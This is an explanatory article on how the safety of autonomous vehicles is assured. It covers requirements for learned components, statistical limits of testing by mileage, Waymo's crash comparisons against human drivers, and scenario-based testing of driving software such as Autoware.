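# Assuring autonomous systems: testing, validation and the case for explainable decisions

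## What assurance means for a machine that decides for itself

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that chooses its own actions without a person directing each step. Driverless cars are the best-known example, but drones, some functions in aircraft, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer also count. Assurance is justified confidence, based on evidence and argument, that such a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. Engineers in car-making, aviation, railways and nuclear power gain that confidence in much the same way, by writing down what the software must do, breaking this into smaller requirements, and checking the finished code against them. This method is harder to apply to autonomous systems because much of their behaviour comes from machine learning, in which a training procedure fits a model to examples and nobody writes the rules the model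 follows.

The border between an autonomous system and a merely automated one is blurred. Dstl's *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, draws it at the ability to respond to situations that nobody programmed or anticipated. People want such systems for this ability, but according to Dstl it also makes confidence in them hard to establish. SAE International, the standards body that defined the levels of driving automation, leaves "autonomous" out of its definitions because state laws, industry and ordinary speech use the word in conflicting ways, as CleanTechnica's *SAE Clarifies Autonomous Driving Levels* (2021) explains.

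### A car, a crossing and a person

Suppose a driverless car is approaching a pedestrian crossing and someone is standing near the kerb. The car has to brake or carry on. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses nearly the same scene to illustrate a safety requirement. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, its object detection component must identify the pedestrians on or close to the crossing, in their correct position.

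Verification means checking that a system meets its specification. For this requirement, engineers could place people at and around a crossing, drive the car up, and record whether the component has found them by the 50-metre mark. Validation means checking that the specified system does what people need from it in real use. A car can pass verification and still fail validation. For example, SMIRK is an open-source emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) limits the system's requirements to upright people, so a detector could overlook someone who has fallen on the road and still meet the specification in full.

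Certification is a formal decision by an authorised body that a system meets stated requirements. The body bases this decision on evidence from assurance, and the decision is only as good as those requirements.

All of this holds only within the operational design domain, the set of conditions (places, weather, traffic, tasks) for which the makers designed the system. A draft of the new United Nations regulation on automated driving emphasized defining it, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley. Borg and colleagues deliberately kept theirs very small: a rural single-lane road with clear markings, a top speed of 70 km/h, clear daytime weather with the sun overhead, no other traffic, and at most one pedestrian. An ordinary city crossing lies far outside it. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is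 acceptably safe for a stated use. Even for this small domain, the safety case for SMIRK's pedestrian detector came to 34 separate pieces of documentation.

### How engineers assure software that people wrote

The car industry's main standard for the safety of electronic systems is ISO 26262. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) went through its software requirements one by one, and their account shows how its method works for software without machine learning.

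Engineers begin with hazards, such as the car failing to brake for a person. They set a safety goal for each hazard and refine it into functional requirements, then technical ones, and finally requirements for particular pieces of hardware and software. At every step someone checks that the more detailed requirements still satisfy the ones above them. Once the code is written, testing works back up through these levels, from single units to the whole system. The standard requires more rigour for greater risks, drawing on a list of 83 software methods that includes coding rules, inspections and several kinds of test. At the end, an engineer should be able to follow a documented path from a line of code back to the hazard it helps to control.

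Part of SMIRK is software of this kind. Its radar logic estimates how many seconds remain before the car hits the object ahead and checks the estimate against a threshold of four seconds. A simplified version would need two lines, one to divide the distance by the closing speed and one to compare the result with four. A tester can work out the right answers beforehand. With an object 50 metres away and a closing speed of 50 km/h, the time left is 3.6 seconds and the program must raise the alarm; at 40 km/h it is 4.5 seconds and the program must not. If a programmer has typed "greater than" instead of "less than", a colleague can spot the mistake by reading the code and see from the requirement who might get hurt. The two lines also cover every distance and speed, including those nobody tested.

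The computer scientist John Rushby argues in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems* that testing the finished product for longer is not enough to assure a safety-critical system. Failures should be so rare that no practical amount of testing would show enough of them, so confidence has to come partly from grounds for believing that the system has no faults. Those grounds depend on stated requirements, a visible design, and the records of development. With machine learning, he argues, engineers have only the training data.

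### What is missing when the behaviour is learned

Radar can establish that something is 50 metres ahead, but in SMIRK a neural network judges whether it is a person or a traffic cone. A neural network is a model with many numerical parameters, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. This leaves a gap in the chain of requirements. Salay and Czarnecki ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. They argue that rules only partly capture such everyday categories, and that examples have to supply the rest of the definition.

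Partial rules can still catch absurd errors. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) gives the example of a rule that a pedestrian must be less than nine feet tall, which lets software reject any taller "pedestrian" as a false alarm. SMIRK has a rule engine based on the fact that pedestrians do not fly. Such rules do not help with harder cases, such as a child half hidden behind a parked van.

The training data partly stand in for the specification. A picture with a box drawn around a person amounts to a requirement to treat similar things as pedestrians, but it doesn't define what counts as similar. A written rule would apply to every case that falls under it, whereas the model's treatment of cases outside the examples depends on what it happened to pick up in training. Salay and Czarnecki add that the examples may contain too few dangerous situations, since these are rare, and that the street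 may change after the engineers have collected their pictures. A good fit to the training examples doesn't show that the model has learned the right thing, because training adjusts the model until it fits them.

Engineers can write requirements for a learned component all the same, provided they write them about its measurable outputs. Hawkins and colleagues turn "identify pedestrians" into demands that the box drawn around a person be at most 10 per cent too large in any dimension, that the position be right to within five pixels, and that the component notice a person with an accuracy of at least 0.93. Borg and colleagues start from one sentence, that SMIRK shall brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, and split it in two. The "if" guards against missed pedestrians. The "only if" guards against ghost braking, where the car slams to a halt for an animal or a cone,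 which can also kill. From there they arrive at figures:

- 93 per cent accuracy for pedestrians within 80 metres
- no more than 7 per cent of pedestrians missed within 50 metres
- in 99 per cent of five-picture sequences, no pedestrian within 80 metres missed in more than one picture

That last figure matters because the camera delivers ten pictures a second, so one miss need not mean that the car fails to brake.

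This is the old traceability, up to a point. But Borg and colleagues took the 93 per cent from the worked example in the York guidance, not from a calculation of how many deaths would be tolerable, and then confirmed by experiment that it suited SMIRK. The figure also measures agreement with labels that people attached to pictures, so it depends on the labellers' judgement of what a pedestrian is and exactly where one stands. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge a "semantic gap" between what people intend and what they manage to write down. They also warn that accuracy is a poor proxy for danger, because reading a 40 mph sign as 30 does much less harm than reading it as 70, though each counts as one error.

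The other loss is readability. A colleague can read "less than four seconds" as a reason, but an inspector who goes through millions of fitted parameters line by line will not find the place where the model classifies a shape as a person. Salay and Czarnecki tried to measure these losses by counting how many of the methods recommended in ISO 26262 would still apply, giving double weight to the strongly recommended ones.

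| What engineers have | Share of code and design review methods still usable | Share of testing methods still usable |
|---|---|---|
| A readable implementation, no specification | 50% | 52% |
| A specification, no readable implementation | 26% | 97% |

These shares measure how well learned components fit a standard written for another kind of software, and give little direct information about how dangerous the components are. They do show that the two losses affect different work: testers don't know what results to expect without a specification, while unreadable code still allows testing but leaves reviewers little to examine. Salay and Czarnecki gave no score for a component that lacks both, which roughly describes a neural network for spotting pedestrians.

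Which loss matters more is debatable. Rushby puts the missing requirements first, reasoning that a critical failure is a failure to meet a safety requirement, and he thinks separate checks during operation might control unpredictable or opaque behaviour. Salay and Czarnecki give readability more independent weight. They point out that even without a written specification, a person who could follow how a pedestrian detector works would notice bad logic in it, because everybody is an expert on what pedestrians look like. That seems right for pedestrians, but the argument would be weaker for tasks where people lack such expertise.

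The difficulty remains even when a model's output is fully repeatable. Developers can freeze a model after training so that it learns nothing more on the road. Flaherty reports in *Getting to trust AI* that the US aviation regulator, the FAA, calls such a model "machine-learned" rather than "machine learning", and that it always gives the same output for the same input. An engineer could feed in one image of the crossing a thousand times, get "no pedestrian" each time, and still not know what in the image produced the answer. Repeatability does help, because a frozen model remains the one the engineers tested, but it helps less on the street, where two approaches to the same crossing never produce quite the same image.

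### How often it is right, and why it did that

How often the braking car decides correctly, across all the crossings and pedestrians it will meet, is a separate question from why it decided as it did on this occasion. A figure such as 93 per cent bears only on the first question, and even an accurate account of one decision cannot provide a rate. Testing is the usual way to obtain a rate, but IDA, an American defence research institute, holds that normal testing cannot cover every context in which an autonomous system might have to decide, and that the system's dependability therefore rests on its decision processes. Knowing why a system made a decision therefore has some bearing on safety, as well as explaining a single event.

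Asking why a system produced an output can mean asking for an explanation or a justification. An explanation is an account of what led to the output, such as that the car braked because its detector reported a person in its path. A justification is an argument that the output was right by a stated standard, such as that braking was required given the information available to the car at the time. Either can hold without the other. If the detector mistook a traffic cone for a person, the explanation is still true, but the car didn't need to brake. If a detector responds to the painted stripes of a crossing and ignores the people on it, stopping when someone is crossing is justified, but the explanation is alarming because the same car may not stop for a person where there are no stripes.

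A collision in California illustrates the difference between explaining a machine's decision and justifying it. On 23 January 2026, a driverless car run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company, struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica during morning drop-off. The child had stepped out from behind an SUV and suffered minor injuries. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* relays the company's account that the car detected the child and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, which begins to explain what the car did. *Child struck by Waymo near elementary school in Santa Monica* (Cota-Robles, 2026) reports that Waymo also offered a justification, telling reporters that the car had braked faster than a human driver could have.

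The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a preliminary evaluation, and its opening notice recorded other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby (NHTSA, 2026). Fox News' *Autonomous Waymo vehicle strikes student near elementary school in Santa Monica, California* reports that investigators want to know whether the car exercised appropriate caution so close to a school. Details of the braking would not settle that, because the doubt is about how fast the car was travelling before the child came into view.

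A justification therefore needs an agreed standard, but a standard can leave open the hard question of how to compare a system with a human driver. The United Nations rules for automated driving adopted in June 2026 require performance at least as good as a competent human driver's, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Waymo's comparison starts when the child appeared. A competent driver who had noticed the children and the double-parked cars might already have slowed down, so a comparison that starts ten seconds earlier could give a different result.

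Openness about a system as a whole is different from explaining its individual decisions. A company can publish a system's operational design domain, training data, test results and even code, and regulators and researchers can learn a good deal about how the system was built and how it performs overall. SMIRK is about as open as a system can be: anyone can download the software, the trained model, 185 gigabytes of labelled images and the complete safety case. Yet Borg and colleagues note that its models produce outputs without explanations. Someone with all of that material would still need other means to find out why the detector missed a particular pedestrian in a particular frame.

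## How much safety can be shown by operating without failure

The most direct way to find out how often a system fails is to run it and count the failures. A long record without failures is evidence of safety, and statistics can measure how strong that evidence is. The length of record needed depends mainly on how rare the failures have to be. If a system may fail once in a thousand uses, a few thousand uses without failure are enough. Road deaths and airliner crashes are so rare that the same reasoning requires hundreds of millions of miles of driving or hundreds of thousands of years of flying.

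### The arithmetic of a clean record

Suppose a car fails with probability p in each mile, and what happens in one mile has no bearing on the next. Its chance of getting through one mile is 1 − p, and its chance of getting through n miles is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. When p is small, this is very nearly exp(−pn), where exp is the exponential function. If the true failure rate were p or higher, a clean run of n miles would therefore have a chance of at most exp(−pn). Engineers who want 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below p drive until that chance has fallen to 5 per cent:

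exp(−pn) = 0.05, which gives n = −ln(0.05)/p ≈ 3.0/p

In other words, they need about three times the average distance between failures at the highest rate they would accept.

For civil airliners, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. Dividing three by that rate gives 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, of continuous operation without failure. For cars, *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, uses the 32,719 deaths on American roads in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. The same calculation gives about 275 million miles without a death.

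The 95 per cent confidence level means that a car no better than the limit would pass such a test at most one time in twenty. It is not the probability that the car is safe. Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50 per cent confidence for components, which would lower the multiplier from 3.0 to 0.7 and the required distance to 64 million miles. At 99 per cent, the multiplier rises to 4.6 and the distance to about 420 million miles.

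A single failure also increases the mileage required. The chance of seeing no more than one failure in n miles is exp(−pn) × (1 + pn), which falls to 5 per cent when pn is about 4.7. One death would therefore raise the requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

### Why testing stops short of one in a billion

A large fleet flies so many hours that even a rate of one failure in a billion hours leaves an appreciable risk. Littlewood and Strigini cite a calculation that, at this rate, 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft carries many critical systems.

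In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait an average of over 1.1 million years to see a failure with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that the cost of these systems rarely allows more than ten copies. Running the tests faster than real time helps with slow systems, but flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second and usually keep their computers busy already.

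Programmers normally repair faults as tests reveal them, so failures become rarer as testing continues. Reliability growth models fit a curve to this improvement and predict the failure rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied one such model to six experimental programs. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. They extended each curve to the aviation target and calculated that testers would have to wait between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program, for the last fault that needed removing to appear.

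Littlewood and Strigini explain that reliability improves more slowly as testing continues, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and each later repair removes a rarer fault. In test data from a command and control system, total testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Data from some large systems suggested that about a third of the faults would each cause an error only once in 5,000 years of running. They argue that better models cannot solve this problem because the failure record holds too little information.

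One solution is to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini mention British nuclear guidelines under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so the plant also needs separate safety mechanisms. Supporting a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible to test.

### Backups that fail together

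Engineers make reliable hardware out of unreliable parts by installing several and using the majority output, so that one faulty part doesn't cause a failure. The software equivalent is to have separate teams write three versions of a program, for example, from one specification and use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two or more versions fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli show how much the estimated reliability depends on assuming independence. At one input a second, that assumption puts the chance of a system failure at about one in 100 million per hour. Without it, the chance for the same three versions could be anywhere from zero to about one in a hundred.

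Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs to test the assumption that the versions fail independently. The versions failed on average seven times in 10,000 inputs, and they failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Separate teams can make similar mistakes, but Littlewood and Strigini give another reason why versions fail together, which would apply even if the teams' mistakes were unrelated. Some inputs are harder than others, so when one version fails, the input is probably a hard one and the next version is more likely to fail too. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version fails on a random half of the hard inputs and on none of the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. Two given versions fail together on one input in 4,000, compared with one in 4 million if their failures were independent.

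Redundancy still helps, but Littlewood and Strigini report that in experiments diverse versions improved reliability much less than independence would imply. The size of the gain is hard to show. Butler and Finelli imagine versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in 10 million hours. Testers could run them for a century, most likely see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the versions were independent, overestimating the reliability of the whole system by a factor of several hundred. Tests of practical length are too short to establish independence at the rates that matter here, though they can refute it.

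### How far a car must drive

Road deaths are more common per hour than the failures that aviation allows, so the amount of testing cars need is closer to what a fleet can drive, though still large. A record without failures gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the rate, or to show an improvement over human drivers. To estimate a rate to within 20 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, testers must observe about 96 failures.

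| What the test should establish, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human one, with no failure seen | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

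The last row allows a one in five chance that the test misses a real improvement. Smaller improvements take more miles to detect, and detecting a 5 per cent reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion. At the time, Google's fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. That project became Waymo, which now runs more than 4,000 cars and drove 50 million miles in a single quarter, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. At that pace, Waymo would cover 275 million miles in about 16 months.

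Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" still holds for the question they asked, which was what anyone could show before the cars went on sale or into service. Waymo collected its miles by carrying passengers, so the public was already exposed to whatever risk the miles later measured. Kalra and Paddock recommended pilot studies and rules that change as evidence comes in, along with other methods such as simulation.

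### Giving credit for what engineers already know

These calculations assume no knowledge of the system before the first mile. Bayesian inference lets an assessor include what was already known. She states how plausible she finds each possible failure rate, then uses Bayes' theorem, a rule of probability, to revise those beliefs in light of the test results. Littlewood and Strigini prefer this approach because it directly gives the probability that the system will complete its next period of operation without failure.

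In their version, two numbers, *a* and *b*, describe the assessor's starting belief, roughly as if she had already seen *a* failures in *b* hours. If she then sees *x* failures in another *t* hours, the numbers become *a* + *x* and *b* + *t*, and her expected failure rate changes from *a*/*b* to (*a* + *x*)/(*b* + *t*). For an assessor who starts in complete ignorance, *t* hours without failure give a probability of *t*/(*t* + *s*) that the next *s* hours will also pass without failure. A thousand hours without failure therefore give a 50% chance that the next thousand will be the same, and reaching that level of confidence for the next billion hours would take a billion hours without failure.

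In the simplest case, where a is 1, the assessor becomes 95 per cent sure that the rate is below p once b + t reaches 3.0/p, so each mile of prior evidence replaces one test mile. An assessor who starts out 66 per cent sure that a car is no deadlier than human drivers has in effect credited it with 100 million miles without a death, and needs another 175 million to become 95 per cent sure.

Few assessors could defend an exact weighting of every possible failure rate. A conservative version of the method needs only one claim from them, such as 90 per cent confidence that the car's death rate is at most a tenth of the human rate. It then assumes the least favourable beliefs that fit this claim, with 90 per cent of the probability at exactly a tenth of the human rate and 10 per cent just above the human rate, where miles without a death do least to rule it out. To reach 95 per cent confidence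 that the car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, the odds must rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1. Driving n miles without a death multiplies the odds by exp(0.9pn), where p is the human rate, so the car needs about 76 million such miles, nearly three quarters fewer than 275 million.

The saving comes almost entirely from the initial claim, since the driving only raises confidence from 90 to 95 per cent. An assessor who starts with 50 per cent confidence needs 300 million miles, more than if she had used no prior belief. Littlewood and Strigini doubt that good development methods can justify very strong starting beliefs, because software engineering has a long history of confident claims for methods with little supporting data.

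### Which miles count

All these results assume that the test miles resemble future miles. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a reliability figure belongs to a system in a particular environment, and that nobody knows how to convert it into a figure for another. For example, Waymo acknowledges that the cities in its crash data have no appreciable snowfall. If the cars moved to a place where one mile in a hundred is snowy, and caused one death per million miles in snow, this alone would add one death per 100 million miles overall, almost as many as human drivers cause. Testing without snow would not have revealed this risk, however many miles the cars drove.

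The formulas also treat each mile as an independent trial. Thousands of cars running the same software can meet the same unusual conditions on one afternoon and make the same mistake, so their miles that day amount to fewer independent tests than the number of miles driven. Deaths also come in clusters, because one crash can kill several people. The estimated rate may still be right on average, but it is less certain than the formulas imply.

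### Waymo's crashes and the human benchmark

The newest figures from a large fleet are Waymo's. They cover 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
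| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in the Waymo or benchmark vehicle | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

Such a comparison depends on which collisions are counted. Companies must report any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, however slight, while human drivers often don't report minor damage. In 41 per cent of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, the impact changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Waymo therefore concentrates on injuries and airbag deployments, which both sets of records capture more reliably. It refocused its public page on the most severe outcomes in June 2025, according to its release notes (Waymo, 2025). The choice is defensible, but Waymo made it about its own results. The download files still include minor collisions.

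The human figures come from police reports in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates differ between neighbourhoods. It cannot adjust for time of day because the available mileage data are annual averages. It also raises the injury benchmark to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that, by a federal estimate, are not reported to police. Without that correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles and the reduction would still be about 74 per cent. The airbag and serious-injury benchmarks have no such correction, so they probably understate how often human drivers have these crashes.

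Waymo calculates 95 per cent confidence intervals with exact methods suited to small counts. Its figures imply about 183 injury crashes where the benchmark predicts 1,024, and about three serious ones where it predicts 58. Allowing for chance but not for error in the benchmark, the reduction would be roughly 79 to 85 per cent for injury crashes and 85 to 99 per cent for serious ones. With so few serious crashes, missing records also matter. Waymo confirms severity from police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it hasn't obtained the report in time.

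The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of American car insurers, reports in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that the cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers in four cities, counting only crashes that a person would typically report to the police. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the researchers read 736 reports on automated vehicles from several companies and judged that only 22 per cent described such crashes. Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026) says 64 of those involved driverless Waymos. A count of that size has a margin of about a quarter either way, so the reduction could be roughly 59 to 75 per cent. The comparison is also not wholly independent, since the mileage came from Waymo, the only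 company to volunteer it.

In both analyses Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers, but the city with the larger reduction differs. In Waymo's data, injury crashes fall by 90 per cent in San Francisco and 65 per cent in Los Angeles. ConsumerAffairs gives the IIHS reductions as 35 per cent in San Francisco and 71 per cent in Los Angeles. It puts the rate in Austin, where the sample was small, at 4 per cent above the human rate. The analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, and Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo Surpasses the Way Too Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the San Francisco result. The evidence that Waymo's cars crash less therefore looks much stronger than the evidence for any exact percentage.

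Other critics object to the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) relays the argument that new cars full of expensive sensors are bound to do well against human drivers, some of whom are distracted or drive old cars, and that the result may mostly reflect automatic emergency braking. Waymo answers that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, still under peer review, that used the newest human-driven cars as the benchmark. The objection is strongest when people use the figures to claim that the software drives better than a careful person, which is closer to the standard that regulators set.

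Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that aggregate dashboards can serve as public relations that play down rare cases, minor incidents and traffic jams, Infobae reports. An average can improve while a particular dangerous behaviour persists.

### Whether anyone can compare deaths yet

Waymo's most severe category combines deaths with injuries that the police classed as incapacitating, so its 95 per cent reduction does not measure deaths alone. Clubic reports that the company does not yet have enough miles to separate out fatal crashes. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, even driving that distance without a death would fall just short of showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars do better. One death, regardless of who was to blame, would raise the required distance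 to 435 million miles.

The national rate is also the wrong comparison because it includes freeways, country roads and motorcycles, while Waymo's figures cover city streets. It also changes over time. Kalra and Paddock note that it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. If the true rate for Waymo's cars were half the 2013 rate, a test would need nearly 2 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Waymo would take nine or ten years to drive that far at its recent pace, or less if its fleet keeps growing.

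The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, because many of the same crashes cause both. But this inference depends on serious crashes involving driverless cars being fatal about as often as those involving human drivers, and three crashes are too few to test that.

### What a software update does to the miles

The software also changed over the several years in which the 271 million miles were driven. Freezing a model keeps it identical to the one that engineers tested, but only until the next release. Strictly, the zero-failure formula applies to one unchanged system, so every update would reset the count to zero. Littlewood and Strigini come close to this position for safety-critical software. They argue that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be than the old one. They see no way to gain confidence in a repair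 except to run the software for a long time without the repair causing a failure. They also cite evidence that some large systems eventually reach a point where a repair is as likely to do harm as good.

It is more reasonable to treat the driving record as evidence about the company's process for approving releases than to discard all the earlier miles or count them all towards the new version. Discarding them seems too harsh when a release changes only a small part of the software, while counting them all assumes that the new version is at least as safe as the old, which the evidence is supposed to show. Waymo does roughly this. It uses a separate safety framework to decide whether each release is ready, and later uses the crash data to check that the framework works.

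A series of safe releases is weaker evidence than it appears from the mileage. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a process has succeeded n times out of n, and the assessor knew nothing beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After 20 safe releases that is about 95 per cent, however many miles each release drove. The formula does not account for the similarity between successive releases, which counts in favour of small updates, and it assumes that the next release is no more novel than the earlier ones.

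Monitoring after an update can catch some problems that the approval process misses. At 50 million miles a quarter and the current crash rate, Waymo should have about 33 injury crashes a quarter, so a release that doubled the rate would stand out within weeks. Serious crashes have happened about once every 90 million miles, or about every five months at that pace, so a doubling could go unnoticed for well over a year.

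## Scenario tests, simulation and formal proof

Engineers usually want to know whether a release is safe before it has driven the hundreds of millions of miles needed to demonstrate safety through a clean record. They can test the car in chosen situations, simulate traffic in which dangerous moments are more common, or try to prove that part of the software behaves correctly. These methods give answers much sooner than driving, but they need extra assumptions, for example that a simulated pedestrian steps off the kerb as a real one would.

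### From driving conditions to test cases

In scenario-based testing, engineers decide in advance what the car will meet. A scenario is a type of situation, such as another car cutting in from the next lane, and a test case is one version of it with all its values fixed. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe such a method for outside testers who cannot inspect the software in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*. In *Part II* (2026), they apply it to Autoware, an open-source driving system.

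The method begins with the operational design domain, which here is city streets with a 30 mph limit, by day, in sunny or cloudy weather. The next step is to pick, from a library of driving skills, 14 that a car needs in these conditions, such as following another car, turning left across oncoming traffic and responding to pedestrians. Each skill is the basis for one scenario.

They then vary the parameters of each scenario. For a cut-in, these are how far ahead the other car is when it starts to move across and how much faster or slower it is going. To find which combinations occur in real traffic, the researchers extracted 11,701 cut-ins from a public collection of recorded driving. For each combination, they calculated how hard the tested car would have to brake to avoid a collision and compared this with how hard human drivers had braked. They dropped combinations that need hardly any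 braking or make a crash unavoidable, and sampled the rest, most densely where the car has to brake hardest. This gave 36 test cases. The car drives each one three times and fails the scenario if it collides even once.

In simulation, Autoware passed 6 of the 14 scenarios. The table shows some of the results.

| Scenario | Test cases | Runs ending in a collision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another car cuts in | 36 | 0% | Pass |
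| Pedestrian crosses at a crossing | 50 | 0% | Pass |
| Left turn across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% | Fail |
| Another car joins the roundabout | 74 | 46% | Fail |
| Oncoming car strays into the lane | 51 | 71% | Fail |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crossing | 33 | 79% | Fail |

Autoware got a perfect score with pedestrians at a crossing but failed a separate test away from one, hitting the pedestrian. The crossing test alone would have made it seem good with pedestrians. The researchers had also bypassed its cameras and other sensors and given the software the exact position of every road user, so the collision came from Autoware's decisions or its control of the car. Because the sensors weren't tested, the perfect score doesn't show that the car would have detected anyone at the crossing.

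A pass means only that there was no collision. In 6 of the 150 runs at the crossing, the car crossed the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it. Liu and colleagues record such margins separately, because near misses frighten people and excessive caution can cause rear-end crashes.

After simulation, testers can move to a closed track. The researchers took a Tesla Model 3 running the company's Full Self-Driving software (version 12.5.5) to a track at the University of Michigan. A child-sized dummy crossed its path on a robotic platform low enough for a car to drive over. The Tesla passed all five of these cases and five more in which a dummy car turned left in front of it. If the five pedestrian cases were drawn at random from the scenario, passing them all would rule out only failure probabilities above 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers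 present the runs as a demonstration that the method works on a real car, and so few runs can't support a stronger claim.

*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) compares the settings in which engineers can test. In a simulator, they can stage a crash without hurting anyone and record everything that happens inside the software. On a track, the car gets real sensor data, but it is harder to repeat a run exactly or trace a fault. On public roads, the car encounters things nobody thought to include, but testers cannot control the conditions and other people share the risk.

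### What coverage leaves out

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the tests have exercised, and it depends on what engineers count. Liu and colleagues report that the kinds of crash in their scenarios made up 63.3 per cent of all crashes reported in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. Those were overwhelmingly crashes by human drivers, who may drive drunk or fall asleep at the wheel, and a driving system may crash in other ways.

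Measuring coverage within a scenario requires an assumption about the untested cases between the tested ones. Liu and colleagues assume that a car which passes one case would also pass similar cases, and they count a smaller neighbourhood around a case as covered when the case is riskier. In the cut-in example, they assume with probability 1 that a covered neighbourhood contains no failure. Their 95 per cent confidence therefore depends on the car behaving much the same from one tested point to the next, which nobody has shown for software with learned components.

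Another way to count is by volume. *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2025) measures how much of the space of possible scenarios is dangerous for a car, regardless of how likely each one is. Testers therefore don't need to collect large amounts of traffic data. But suppose one car fails in 1 per cent of the space, where the cut-ins happen every day, and another fails in a different 1 per cent, where they happen once in ten years. The two cars would get the same score. To turn volume into a crash rate, testers have to weight each scenario by its probability, which requires that traffic data.

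ISO 21448 is an international standard for hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. A separate standard, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a failed sensor or a programming error. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the engineers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Autoware's results provide examples for most of these categories.

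| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A pedestrian at a crossing, with perfect sensor data | A pedestrian away from a crossing |
| Unknown | Situations that nobody has considered but the car would handle | A fault at a roundabout, until the tests exposed it |

Engineers deal with known hazardous scenarios by improving the design or restricting where the car may drive, but they have to find the unknown ones first. In a simulation of a small roundabout, the driving software Autoware changed its planned path to avoid a car that was edging in, then got stuck. This happened only when the two cars were in a particular position relative to each other. A tester could have run dozens of cases of joining traffic at a roundabout without producing that position. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

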